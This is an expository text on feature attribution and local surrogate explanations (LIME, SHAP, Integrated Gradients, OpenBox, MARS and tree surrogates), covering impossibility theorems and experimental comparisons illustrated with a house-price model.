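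These comparisons favour the piecewise explanation, because its regions depend on the model's own output. One of the Boston regions, for example, is "predicted price above 35". A reader has to run the model to find out which of the four linear formulas applies to a house, and by then already knows the prediction. Knowing which quarter of the output range a house falls into fixes the output to within an eighth of the range, even without a linear fit. The single linear model and the tree are not given this information. Regions defined by the attributes alone, such as "above 3,000 square feet", would give a fairer comparison and a more usable explanation.

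### Networks that are already piecewise linear

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, short for rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. The two-piece explanation of house prices is itself a small network of this type:

83.3 + 50 × max(0, x) + 100 × max(0, x − 2)

The second unit switches on at 3,000 square feet, where x = 2, and raises the slope from 50 to 150.

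A larger network works in the same way. Each input switches some units on and leaves the others off. Inputs with the same on–off pattern form a region with flat sides, and within it the network is a single linear function. Nearly every input therefore has an exact linear explanation for the analyst to find.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use a method called OpenBox to find the linear function that a network applies to a given case, along with the inequalities that bound the region where that function holds. OpenBox records which units are on for that case and multiplies the network's weights through. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the weights. For a network that classifies cases, the linear function gives a score for each class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

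The researchers applied OpenBox to small networks that tell two kinds of clothing apart in images. With ten hidden units, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. The boots-and-bags network used 78 of them, and the coats-and-pullovers network used 23. Each network had 8,000 training images, so the average region held about 100 images for boots and bags and 350 for coats and pullovers. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the network's output every time, as it must. LIME's surrogates came close for boots and bags but were far off for coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities fell outside the range 0 to 1.

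An exact explanation can still be hard to read, and Chu and colleagues found the weights for coats and pullovers cluttered. They then trained new networks with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. Accuracy on new images of coats and pullovers barely changed, from 86.8% to 86.7%, and the weights became much easier to interpret. For boots and bags, the number of regions fell from 78 to three. This approach simplifies the model itself, so only someone who can retrain the model can use it.

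The maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows. For networks with many inputs and equally wide layers, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this maximum is at least on the order of 2^(2N/3), where N is the number of hidden units.

Ordinary networks have far fewer linear regions than these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a network that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units, and show that adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the teeth. For networks with random starting weights, they prove that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten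 digits and found that a line through the data crossed roughly as many regions as the network had hidden units, before and after training.

That is still enough to make the regions tiny. In the same experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. For N = 192 hidden units, this is between 0.002 and 0.008 in the units of the inputs. The exact linear explanation of a case is therefore certain to hold only for very small changes to the input.

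The explanation can still be useful outside the region. Crossing one boundary normally switches a single unit, which changes the slopes only by that unit's contribution. A line can remain a good approximation across many regions if those changes are small or cancel out. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites a finding that the regions near a trained network's data tend to be relatively simple. For someone planning a large extension to a house, an approximate line with a known error over 500 square feet is more useful than an exact one over half a square foot.

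In general, an analyst cannot quickly find out how many pieces an exact explanation of the whole network would need. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting these pieces, called linear regions, is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is NP-hard under most definitions of a region. No fast method can therefore work for all networks unless P = NP, although trained networks may be easier than the worst case.

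### Attribution methods as linear fits

Many explanation methods return one number per attribute for a single prediction, called a feature attribution. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of these methods all fit a linear surrogate around the case. They differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. The common form is

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

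where x₀ is the case, ξ is the random change that produces a variant, Z is the distribution of those changes, which defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ is the loss.

| Method | How it varies the case | What the fit matches | Result for a linear model with weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds normally distributed noise | outputs | w |
| SmoothGrad | adds normally distributed noise | rates of change | w |
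| Vanilla Gradients | adds noise that shrinks to nothing | rates of change | w |
| Integrated Gradients | scales all attributes by one factor between 0 and 1 | rates of change | w × x |
| Gradient × Input | scales by a factor that approaches 1 | rates of change | w × x |
| LIME | sets random attributes to zero, favouring close variants | outputs | w × x |
| KernelSHAP | sets random attributes to zero, with weights from game theory | outputs | w × x |
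| Occlusion | sets one attribute at a time to zero | changes in output | w × x |

The version of LIME in this table switches attributes on and off. LIME's procedure for tabular data is closer to C-LIME, but it centres its random samples on the average of the data instead of on the case being explained.

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. It relies on a distance between the model and the family of surrogates:

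d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in G can achieve over all inputs

For house prices and straight lines, with the absolute gap as the loss, d(f, G) is $50,000, the error of the best single line. By the theorem, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of a case has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) in another neighbourhood of the same case.

The proof starts with the input where the explanation is most wrong, anywhere in the model's range. The second neighbourhood is the straight path from the case to that input. The largest loss on this path is the explanation's worst loss overall, and by definition every surrogate's worst loss is at least d(f, G).

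The line that touches the house-price curve at 2,000 square feet has its largest error at 5,000 square feet, where it is $225,000 too low. The second neighbourhood in the proof would therefore run from 2,000 to 5,000 square feet, and few people would consider houses of those two sizes similar. The theorem proves that a line cannot be faithful everywhere unless the model is nearly a line. It puts no limit on how far away the failure is or how many cases it affects, and it doesn't show that an explanation fails in any neighbourhood that a user would choose.

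The proof also does not compare one method with another. Han and colleagues did this in an experiment on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 attributes of a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the attributes that each method had ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those attributes to zero, the five methods that scale attributes or set them to zero did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. A test of faithfulness can therefore favour methods that alter cases in the same way as the test does.

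To choose among methods, they propose as a minimum requirement that the explanation recover the model exactly when the model is itself linear and so belongs to the family of surrogates. For continuous attributes, the methods that add noise meet this requirement, and the other five return w × x (last column of the table). An experiment with a linear regression on the life-expectancy data agreed with these results. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input can also meet the requirement after a small change to the loss, which amounts to no longer multiplying by the input.

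For attributes that are either present or absent, such as a garage, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for attributes with several separate values, which would include the number of bathrooms.

The difference between w and w × x matters to anyone who wants a trend. Suppose a linear model adds $100,000 for every thousand square feet above the first thousand. For a 4,000-square-foot house, where x = 3, Vanilla Gradients returns 100 and Integrated Gradients returns 300. The 300 is the total price added by the extra 3,000 square feet, in thousands of dollars, and a reader who took it for a rate would overestimate the value of an extension threefold. For the same house under the curved house-price model, Vanilla Gradients returns 150, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion return 225, and Gradient × Input returns 450, and only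 the 150 is the model's rate of change at that size.

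## Theory: what a feature's score says about the direction of change

For the 4,000-square-foot house, Integrated Gradients returned a score of 225, while the model's rate was 150. The score was too large to be the rate but had the right sign, which isn't guaranteed either. A feature attribution can be positive when increasing the feature would lower the model's output, or negative when increasing it would raise the output.

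People commonly read the sign of a feature's score as a direction of change. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, for example, explains that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output of the model", here the predicted risk of an adverse event. That is correct if it means that the patient's value, compared with other values, pushed the prediction up. An even higher value would not necessarily push it up further.

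Take the model

f(x) = x(4 − x)

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 2, then falls back to 0 at x = 4. At x = 3 the output is 3. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common attribution methods, both give x a score of +3 at that point with x = 0 as the baseline. But the slope there is −2, and raising x to 3.5 lowers the output to 1.75.

### Scores compare a case with a baseline

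Both methods compare the case with a baseline, which can be one input or a set of inputs. Integrated Gradients usually uses a single input, such as one with every attribute at zero. It averages the model's slope for each attribute along a straight line from the baseline to the case, then multiplies that average by the attribute's distance from its baseline value. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 4 to −2, so its average is 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the score of 3.

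SHAP usually takes the training data as its baseline. It starts from a row of the data and switches the attributes, one at a time, to the values of the case. An attribute's score is the average change in output when its turn comes, over all rows and all possible orders. (This is the version in most software. Another version takes correlations between attributes into account.)

With a single attribute, both scores are simply the output for the case minus the output for the baseline, or minus its average if the baseline has many rows. For the house-price model f(x) = 100 + 25x², whose average price is $233,300, SHAP gives these scores:

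| Living area (sq ft) | Model's price ($k) | Score ($k) | Model's rate ($k per 1,000 sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | −133.3 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 125 | −108.3 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 200 | −33.3 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 325 | +91.7 | 150 |
| 5,000 | 500 | +266.7 | 200 |

In this model, more space never lowers the price, but every house below about 3,310 square feet has a negative score because its price is below average. An owner who read the score of −108.3 as advice against adding space would avoid building an extension that adds value.

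The same thing happens with a linear model. If every thousand square feet adds $100,000, the 2,000-square-foot house has a score of −100 because it is a thousand square feet smaller than the average house. A reader who knows the model is linear can recover the rate by dividing the score by the distance from the average. With the curved model, the same division gives $108,300, but the true rate is $50,000.

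The score also depends on the other people in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau et al., 2025) gives the example of a model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. This person's score for x₂ is −3 if other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The model, the person and the slope of −8 are the same in both cases.

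### Completeness and linearity

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that people often cite in their favour. The first is completeness. For a case x and a baseline X, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline:

score₁ + … + score_d = f(x) − average of f(X)

A reader can therefore treat the scores as a breakdown of the prediction. For instance, the $325,000 predicted for the 4,000-square-foot house is the average price plus $91,700 for its size.

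The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per attribute, then each attribute gets the same score its curve would get alone. "Linear" here describes how the method treats sums, so the model's curves can have any shape.

Together, the two properties fix the scores of every model without interactions:

scoreⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ(Xⱼ)

where fⱼ is the curve for attribute j. The slope of the curve at xⱼ doesn't appear in this formula. The average, on the other hand, depends on the curve's values everywhere in the baseline, including far from the case.

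### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a general result. They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one attribute increases within some distance δ of the case. A test is any rule that takes the scores and returns a probability of answering "falls". The researchers judge it by two numbers:

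- Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "rises", for whichever rising model the test handles worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "falls", for whichever falling model the test handles worst.

A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each. One who always answers "falls" has 0 and 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any test,

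specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no test based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than such guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the case, such as "changes" and "stays the same".

The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. It also requires the class of possible models to contain functions that show either behaviour near the case and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units meet the second requirement unless they are very small.

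The proof builds models that differ near the case but have the same score. A version of it works for the example above. Let the model be 9 − 2x between x = 2 and x = 4, so that it falls around x = 3, and let it be a straight line with slope s below x = 2. Its output at the baseline of 0 is 5 − 2s, so the score at x = 3 is

3 − (5 − 2s) = 2s − 2

Changing s can produce any score without affecting the model's behaviour near the case. With s = 2.5 the score is +3, the same as for the model f(x) = x, whose output rises with x, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart. With s = 1 the score is zero, although the output still falls by 2 for each unit increase in x.

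A zero score is therefore not evidence that the model ignores an attribute. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers studying cancer trials who took near-zero Shapley values, which SHAP calculates, to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem does not strictly cover that case, because it concerns attributes with more than a few possible values and a criterion has only two, but the inference still needs some other justification.

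This result is stronger than the "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues because the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the reader asked about. Their theorem, which treats the same methods as local linear fits, allows the failure to be far from the case being explained.

### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem covers the worst case, so a test that fails on some models could still work well on most. To show that failures are not rare, Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ask about the slope at x = 1. They prove that the score has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. Their proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, although the proposition does not state this. If the baseline is instead fixed at 0.8 and n = 2, the score and the slope have opposite signs for only about 2% of the models.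 A model is less likely to change direction between the baseline and the case when the two are close.

Their experiments used five tabular datasets, on the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone, and three collections of small images. For each dataset they trained 10 neural networks and explained 20 test cases. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case and shifted one attribute by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the output was higher on average above or below the attribute's original value, and whether it varied unusually much.

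They predicted these answers from the scores, using 40 different thresholds, and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the curves were close to the line for random guessing in almost every experiment. Three simpler local methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME) did much better than guessing on some of the tables but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which made their slopes a better guide. They show the results as plots rather than summary scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

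The direction experiment tests the common reading, in which a higher score means that more of the attribute raises the output. The house prices show that this reading fails even for a linear model, because the score changes sign at the average. SHAP could therefore have performed close to chance even if every network had been linear. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation, since it generally did worse with the data average as its baseline than with each attribute's minimum, which no case can fall below. The experiment is good evidence against the common reading, but it does not show how well a reader would do by dividing each score by the distance from the baseline. The theorem also covers that approach, but only in the worst case.

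Recent evidence from a very different setting is also mostly negative. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for features inside a language model with the measured effects of changing those features, and most of the associations were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores were better at indicating the sign of an effect than at identifying the features involved.

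### Slopes and small changes

Plain gradients are neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently small change, the slope at the case separates models that respond to an attribute from those that don't, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1. But how small the change must be depends on the model, and a reader can't determine it from the slope alone.

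Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that this gap is serious. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction for the case alone does not. Without further knowledge of the model, a gradient is uninformative, because tiny wiggles can give an almost straight-line model any slope at the case while leaving its other predictions practically unchanged. A gradient becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change.

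That limit is the M of the previous section, the largest size of the second derivative. If the slope at the case is s, the output keeps moving in the same direction for a distance of at least |s|/M. For f(x) = x(4 − x) at x = 3, s is −2 and M is 2, so the direction stays the same for at least one unit either way. The bound is exact here because the curve turns at x = 2.

The results for SHAP are similar. Günther and colleagues prove that its scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even for additive models whose curves are such trees, but informative once the depth is limited. They count an explanation as informative if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a tiny region. This is a low standard, so failing it is a serious defect, and an explanation can meet it without being useful.

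A correct direction can also lead to a bad decision if the change is large. In another example from Vo and colleagues, an insurer scores a customer's risk as x², and the customer has x = 5. The insurer discloses the tangent line, 10x − 25, which predicts that lowering x to 2 would reduce the score by 30. The customer makes the change at a cost equivalent to 27 points, but the true score falls from 25 to 4, a reduction of only 21, which is less than the cost. Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate can rule out such losses for every possible cost only if it never overstates the improvement.

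### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ of the case, and that the output never changes faster than a rate L. They prove that n runs can achieve a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

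With L = 1, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in the attribute, the expression in brackets is 0.6, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If several attributes may change together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The researchers estimate that ten attributes would need roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

Answering a question about a specific change takes much less computation. An analyst can find exactly how a 500-square-foot extension changes the model's prediction for the 2,000-square-foot house by running the model once more. But this requires access to the model, which a loan applicant usually doesn't have. The answer also covers only one change to one house, so it doesn't give the overview that people want from a trend explanation.

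Other researchers have looked for attribution methods that escape the theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but gives up completeness. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a more local alternative to SHAP because SHAP depends on the model's behaviour away from the input being explained. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues rank the internal parts of language models by training the ranking on a task that the user specifies. They argue that the theorem does not apply to their method because it optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. However, the ranking shows only which parts matter for the task, not whether an output rises or falls when an attribute increases.

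### Reading many scores together

Several scores together can show a trend that a single score can't. In a model without interactions, an attribute's score is its curve shifted by a constant, so the difference between its scores at two values equals the change in the model's output. In the table of house prices, the score rises from −108.3 at 2,000 square feet to −33.3 at 3,000, and the price rises by the same $75,000. Plotting the scores of many houses against their size would reproduce the shape of the model's curve exactly. Analysts often draw such charts, called SHAP dependence plots.

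When features interact, the plot of a feature's score can suggest the wrong direction of change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. The score for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for 53-year-olds, so the doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. The paper shows a patient for whom this reasoning fails. The score for age rises with age among the 50 most similar patients, but raising only this patient's age lowers the predicted risk. Changing age can also change the scores of the other features, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

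They propose that the supplier of the explanation should check for this and report the result on an "explanation card". The supplier takes the patients most similar to the one in question, varies each one's age, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as lines around the plot. If the two lines are close together, the plot describes the model's response well in that region. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read the plot as a trend.

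### Scores for groups of attributes

Interactions also cause a problem unrelated to slopes. Suppose a model adds $20,000 to the price of a house that has both a garage and a driveway, and nothing for either alone. Compared with a house that has neither, SHAP gives each a score of $10,000. These scores add up to the right amount for the pair, but each overstates the effect of having that feature alone by $10,000. No other two scores have a smaller total error, whereas a single score of $20,000 for the pair has none.

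*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies this error for larger functions. Its example model takes yes-or-no attributes, divided into three equal blocks. The model's output is 1 if all the attributes in the first two blocks are present, plus 1 if all those in the last two are. For every subset of the attributes, the paper compares the model's output when only that subset is present with the sum of the subset's scores. It proves a lower bound on the total error of any single-attribute scores, and its calculations show it growing exponentially with the number of attributes.

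Some of that growth arises only because the number of subsets doubles with each attribute. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 subsets, and the output is zero for nearly all of them, so scoring every attribute zero gives an average error of only 0.008. But those scores are not complete, because they add up to 0 and the full output is 2. For this function, requiring completeness makes the average error large. Complete scores must add up to 2, so the sum of the scores in a subset averages 1 over all subsets, and the average error is at least 0.99.

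Two group scores, one for each combination that raises the model's output, remove the error entirely. More generally, a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. The theorem assumes that the groups are known, and finding them is harder. The researchers' system learns the groups from data and predicts from them. It misclassified 26.7% of the photographs in one set, compared with 9.7% for the original network and 30.6% for a version that used only the fifth of each image with the highest SHAP scores. The system was tested on images and text, but not on tabular data.

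Grouping attributes handles interactions, but the scores still may not show the direction of change. The model x(4 − x) has only one attribute, so there is nothing to group, yet at x = 3 its score is +3 and its slope is −2.

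## Computational experiments on explanations of single predictions

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around the case. Several research groups have replaced the linear model with hinge functions or trees and measured whether the new surrogate follows the black-box model more closely. It usually does, but in the studies that also fitted a linear model to better sample points, much of the difference disappeared.

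### A different slope on each side

Take the earlier house-price model f(x) = 100 + 25x², where x is the living area above 1,000 square feet, in thousands. A 3,000-square-foot house therefore has x = 2. Let its neighbourhood be all houses up to 1,000 square feet smaller or larger. The least-squares line over that range is

208.3 + 100(x − 2)

which adds or removes $100k per thousand square feet. A hinge function such as max(0, x − 2) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 1. With one hinge facing each way, the best fit is

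195.8 + 125 × max(0, x − 2) − 75 × max(0, 2 − x)

For a house that is 1,000 square feet larger, the first hinge equals 1 and the second equals 0, so the price rises by $125k. For a house that is 1,000 square feet smaller, the price falls by $75k. Both changes match the model exactly, while the line is $25k off each time. The root mean squared error (RMSE) over the neighbourhood falls from $7,500 to $1,900.

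The reader now has to remember two rates instead of one. The kink is also an artefact, because the model's curve has a single rate of $100k at that house, which the line gives correctly. The hinges are more accurate than the line for an extension of 1,000 square feet, but less accurate for one of ten square feet.

*Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a method called PL-LIME that puts such a bend at the explained case for every attribute. In simplified form, the surrogate is

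g(z) = base + Σⱼ sⱼ × [aⱼ × max(0, zⱼ − xⱼ) − bⱼ × max(0, xⱼ − zⱼ)]

where x is the case, z is an input near it, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the slopes above and below the case's value of attribute j. PL-LIME first estimates these effects. It then multiplies each attribute's whole effect by a factor sⱼ that cannot be negative, and an attribute whose factor shrinks to zero drops out.

LIME selects attributes in a separate step, which can discard an attribute that matters. Suppose a model predicts a building's energy demand, which is lowest at 18 degrees and rises equally on both sides. Near 18 degrees, the best-fitting line for temperature is flat, so a linear selection step drops temperature. A selection step that uses non-linear effects can keep it.

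The paper reports that PL-LIME has higher local faithfulness and stability than LIME on synthetic and real data, with the "explanation budget" held fixed. The comparison depends on what this budget counts. If it counts attributes, a five-attribute explanation contains five slopes under LIME and ten under PL-LIME.

### Hinges fitted inside a ball

The most extensive numbers come from a method that Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) described in *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* and tested further in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2026). It uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, which are weighted sums of hinge functions. The procedure is:

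1. Draw a random direction from the case, then a random distance, and place a point there. The distances follow LIME's weighting, so the points are dense where LIME would give large weights, and a maximum radius keeps them inside a ball.
2. Run the points through the black-box model.
3. Add hinges in pairs, each time choosing the attribute and the bending point that reduce the squared error most. Products of hinges can represent interactions.
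4. Remove the terms that contribute least, using a criterion that penalises complexity.
5. Combine the coefficients of each attribute's hinges into one score.

The researchers used five datasets on wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease, with 9 to 32 attributes each. For each dataset they trained three classifiers: naive Bayes, a random forest of 200 trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. They tried six kernel widths, for a total of 90 combinations. To score each surrogate, they generated 50,000 points around the case and computed the RMSE between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's.

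The experiments also included LEMON, an earlier method that fits a straight line to points sampled from the same kind of ball. The gap between LIME and LEMON is therefore mainly due to the sampling, and the gap between LEMON and MARS is due to the hinges.

| Kernel width | LIME | Line in a ball (LEMON) | Hinges in a ball (MARS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
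| 0.5 | 21.3 | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| 1.0 | 23.3 | 17.2 | 12.5 |
| LIME's default | 42.2 | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| 4.0 | 56.4 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

*RMSE in percentage points of probability, averaged over the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier.*

Explanations with hinges had lower error than linear explanations fitted to samples from the same ball in 83 of the 90 combinations, tied in five and had higher error in two. This is good evidence that the classifiers are non-linear within the neighbourhoods tested. But at LIME's default width, changing the sampling removes 25 points of error, and adding hinges removes fewer than three more. Shrestha and colleagues report an average error reduction of 65% against LIME and 32% against LEMON. Only the 32% measures what the hinges contribute, because the 65% also includes the effect of the change in sampling.

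LIME's poor results at the wide settings are also weaker evidence against it than they seem. A surrogate that always predicted 50% could not have an RMSE above 50 points, yet LIME averages 56 at a width of 4, probably because of where the test points lie. For the wine data at the default width, a typical test point is almost ten standard deviations from the case, if the attributes are standardised as in LIME, whereas a typical wine is less than four from the average wine. LIME fits its line to variants drawn from the spread of the data, so this test evaluates the line far outside the range where it was fitted, on inputs unlike any real wine.

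It is hard to tell how much simplicity was lost in gaining the extra faithfulness. MARS takes a maximum number of terms and a maximum degree of interaction, but the papers give no values for them, so one cannot compare the linear and MARS explanations at equal complexity. The papers state that MARS keeps roughly the same interpretability as linear regression, but they support this with a citation and report no test with readers.

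The last step of the procedure also discards the bend. In the house example, adding the two hinge coefficients gives 125 − 75 = 50, which is the difference between the two slopes, not a rate of change. If the price rose by a steady $100k per thousand square feet, the coefficients would be 100 and −100, and the score would be zero. The papers describe this step only as "aggregating" the coefficients, and another rule might avoid this result, but no single number can convey two slopes. The RMSE measures the fit of the full set of hinges, so a reader who sees only the scores does not benefit from that accuracy.

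### Trees with a linear model in each leaf

In *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, Lahiri and Edakunni (2020) had already used a piecewise linear surrogate around a single case. They found the 20 training cases most similar to it and trained a generative network to produce 500 synthetic cases like them. They then grew a decision tree with a separate linear model in each leaf. The explanation consists of the conditions that lead to the case's leaf and the weights of the linear model there.

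One experiment explained predictions from a random forest trained on 10,000 loans. The attribute weights in one borrower's explanation applied as long as the borrower had opened more than 3.5 accounts in the past 24 months and had a credit utilisation of at most 81.4. Above 81.4, different attributes became the most important. An ordinary LIME explanation doesn't include such limits, so its reader cannot know where the linear approximation stops applying.

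Lahiri and Edakunni compared the surrogates themselves by fitting each one to the points that LIME generates. They explained 25 predictions of a random forest on each of seven datasets. For the three regression datasets, they divided the RMSE by the standard deviation of the forest's outputs. The linear model tree reduced this error from 0.83 to 0.56 for forest fires, from 0.46 to 0.33 for the age of abalone, and from 0.58 to 0.40 for the fuel consumption of cars. On the four classification datasets, agreement with the forest rose from 88–93% to 97–99%. An ordinary decision tree without linear models did equally well on three of those four, so on those three the gain came from splitting the neighbourhood rather than from the linear models.

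The researchers computed those scores on the same points they used for fitting, which favours the more flexible surrogate. A classification tree could have 16 leaves, with only about 31 points to fit each leaf's model. Their other tests suggest that the advantage is easily lost. When they fitted the tree to the generative network's points and scored it on LIME's, its error on the three numerical datasets was between 1.2 and 14.3 standard deviations, whereas always predicting the average would give an error of 1. Agreement on the classification datasets was between 62% and 81%.

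LIME's line also did badly in the opposite direction, with errors between 0.89 and 1.71, but never as badly as the tree did on forest fires. Lahiri and Edakunni blame noise in LIME's points. Extrapolation is another possible cause, since a steep line fitted to a tight cluster of points can be very wrong just outside the cluster.

A further test looked at cases that met the conditions reported by the tree. The surrogate predicted the same class as the forest for 76% to 80% of them, on datasets about credit, income and reoffending. On the synthetic neighbourhoods of the same three datasets, the two agreed for 95% to 97% of cases. The drop is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the two tests used forests of different sizes. The lower figure is the relevant one for a reader who applies the stated rule to another borrower.

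### Trees with soft splits

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, uses a curved surrogate. It fits a decision tree to LIME's weighted points, then rewrites the tree as a small neural network that replaces each yes-or-no split with a smooth transition, tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold and γ sets the sharpness. Gradient descent then adjusts the thresholds and leaf values to bring the network's outputs closer to the black-box model's. The explanation is either a set of rules or the slope of the surrogate at the case being explained.

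The black-box model was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table also includes GLIME, which fits a straight line, as LIME does, but draws its points directly from the neighbourhood.

| Dataset | Line (LIME) | Line (GLIME) | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
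| Digits | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

*Local R² between the surrogate's and the network's outputs.*

Flexibility helps most on California housing, where the neural tree captures almost all of the network's local variation and neither line captures half. The gains are smaller on the other datasets. As in the ball experiments, better sampling makes a straight line much more faithful, here providing nearly two thirds of the average improvement. GLIME's line is more faithful than the neural tree on breast cancer and Ames housing, and its score is within 0.07 of the tree's on three other datasets. This assumes that the scores are comparable, but methods that draw different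 points may have different neighbourhoods.

The paper also varied the depth of the black-box network. As it added hidden layers, the R² of LIME's line declined steeply, and with three or more layers it often fell below 0.2. The neural tree's score fell much less. The paper concludes that linear models are "fundamentally incapable" of approximating deep networks. Its main experiment does not fit that conclusion well, because the line's average R² was above 0.2 on all eight datasets and close to 0.9 on two, even though the network had four hidden layers. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood.

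The paper assumes that the tree is readable, arguing that a person can still trace the path from the root to a leaf. This is less true when the splits are soft. An ordinary split sends a case entirely to one side. With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, and an attribute scaled from 0 to 1, a case that is 0.3 above the threshold gets a value of tanh(0.3) = 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. Before fine-tuning, both branches therefore contribute substantially to its prediction, and a single path describes only part of the calculation. If the explanation is instead the slope at the case, it is again one weight per attribute, and the R² of the whole tree does not measure how faithful those weights are.

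### When a straight line is enough

Plain LIME was already adequate for the diabetes and Ames housing data. In the ball experiments at the narrowest width, the line's typical error (RMSE) was at most two percentage points in 8 of the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier. Replacing the line with hinges in those cases would bring an improvement that few readers would notice. A small RMSE can also mean that the model's output barely changes in the neighbourhood, so an R² should accompany it.

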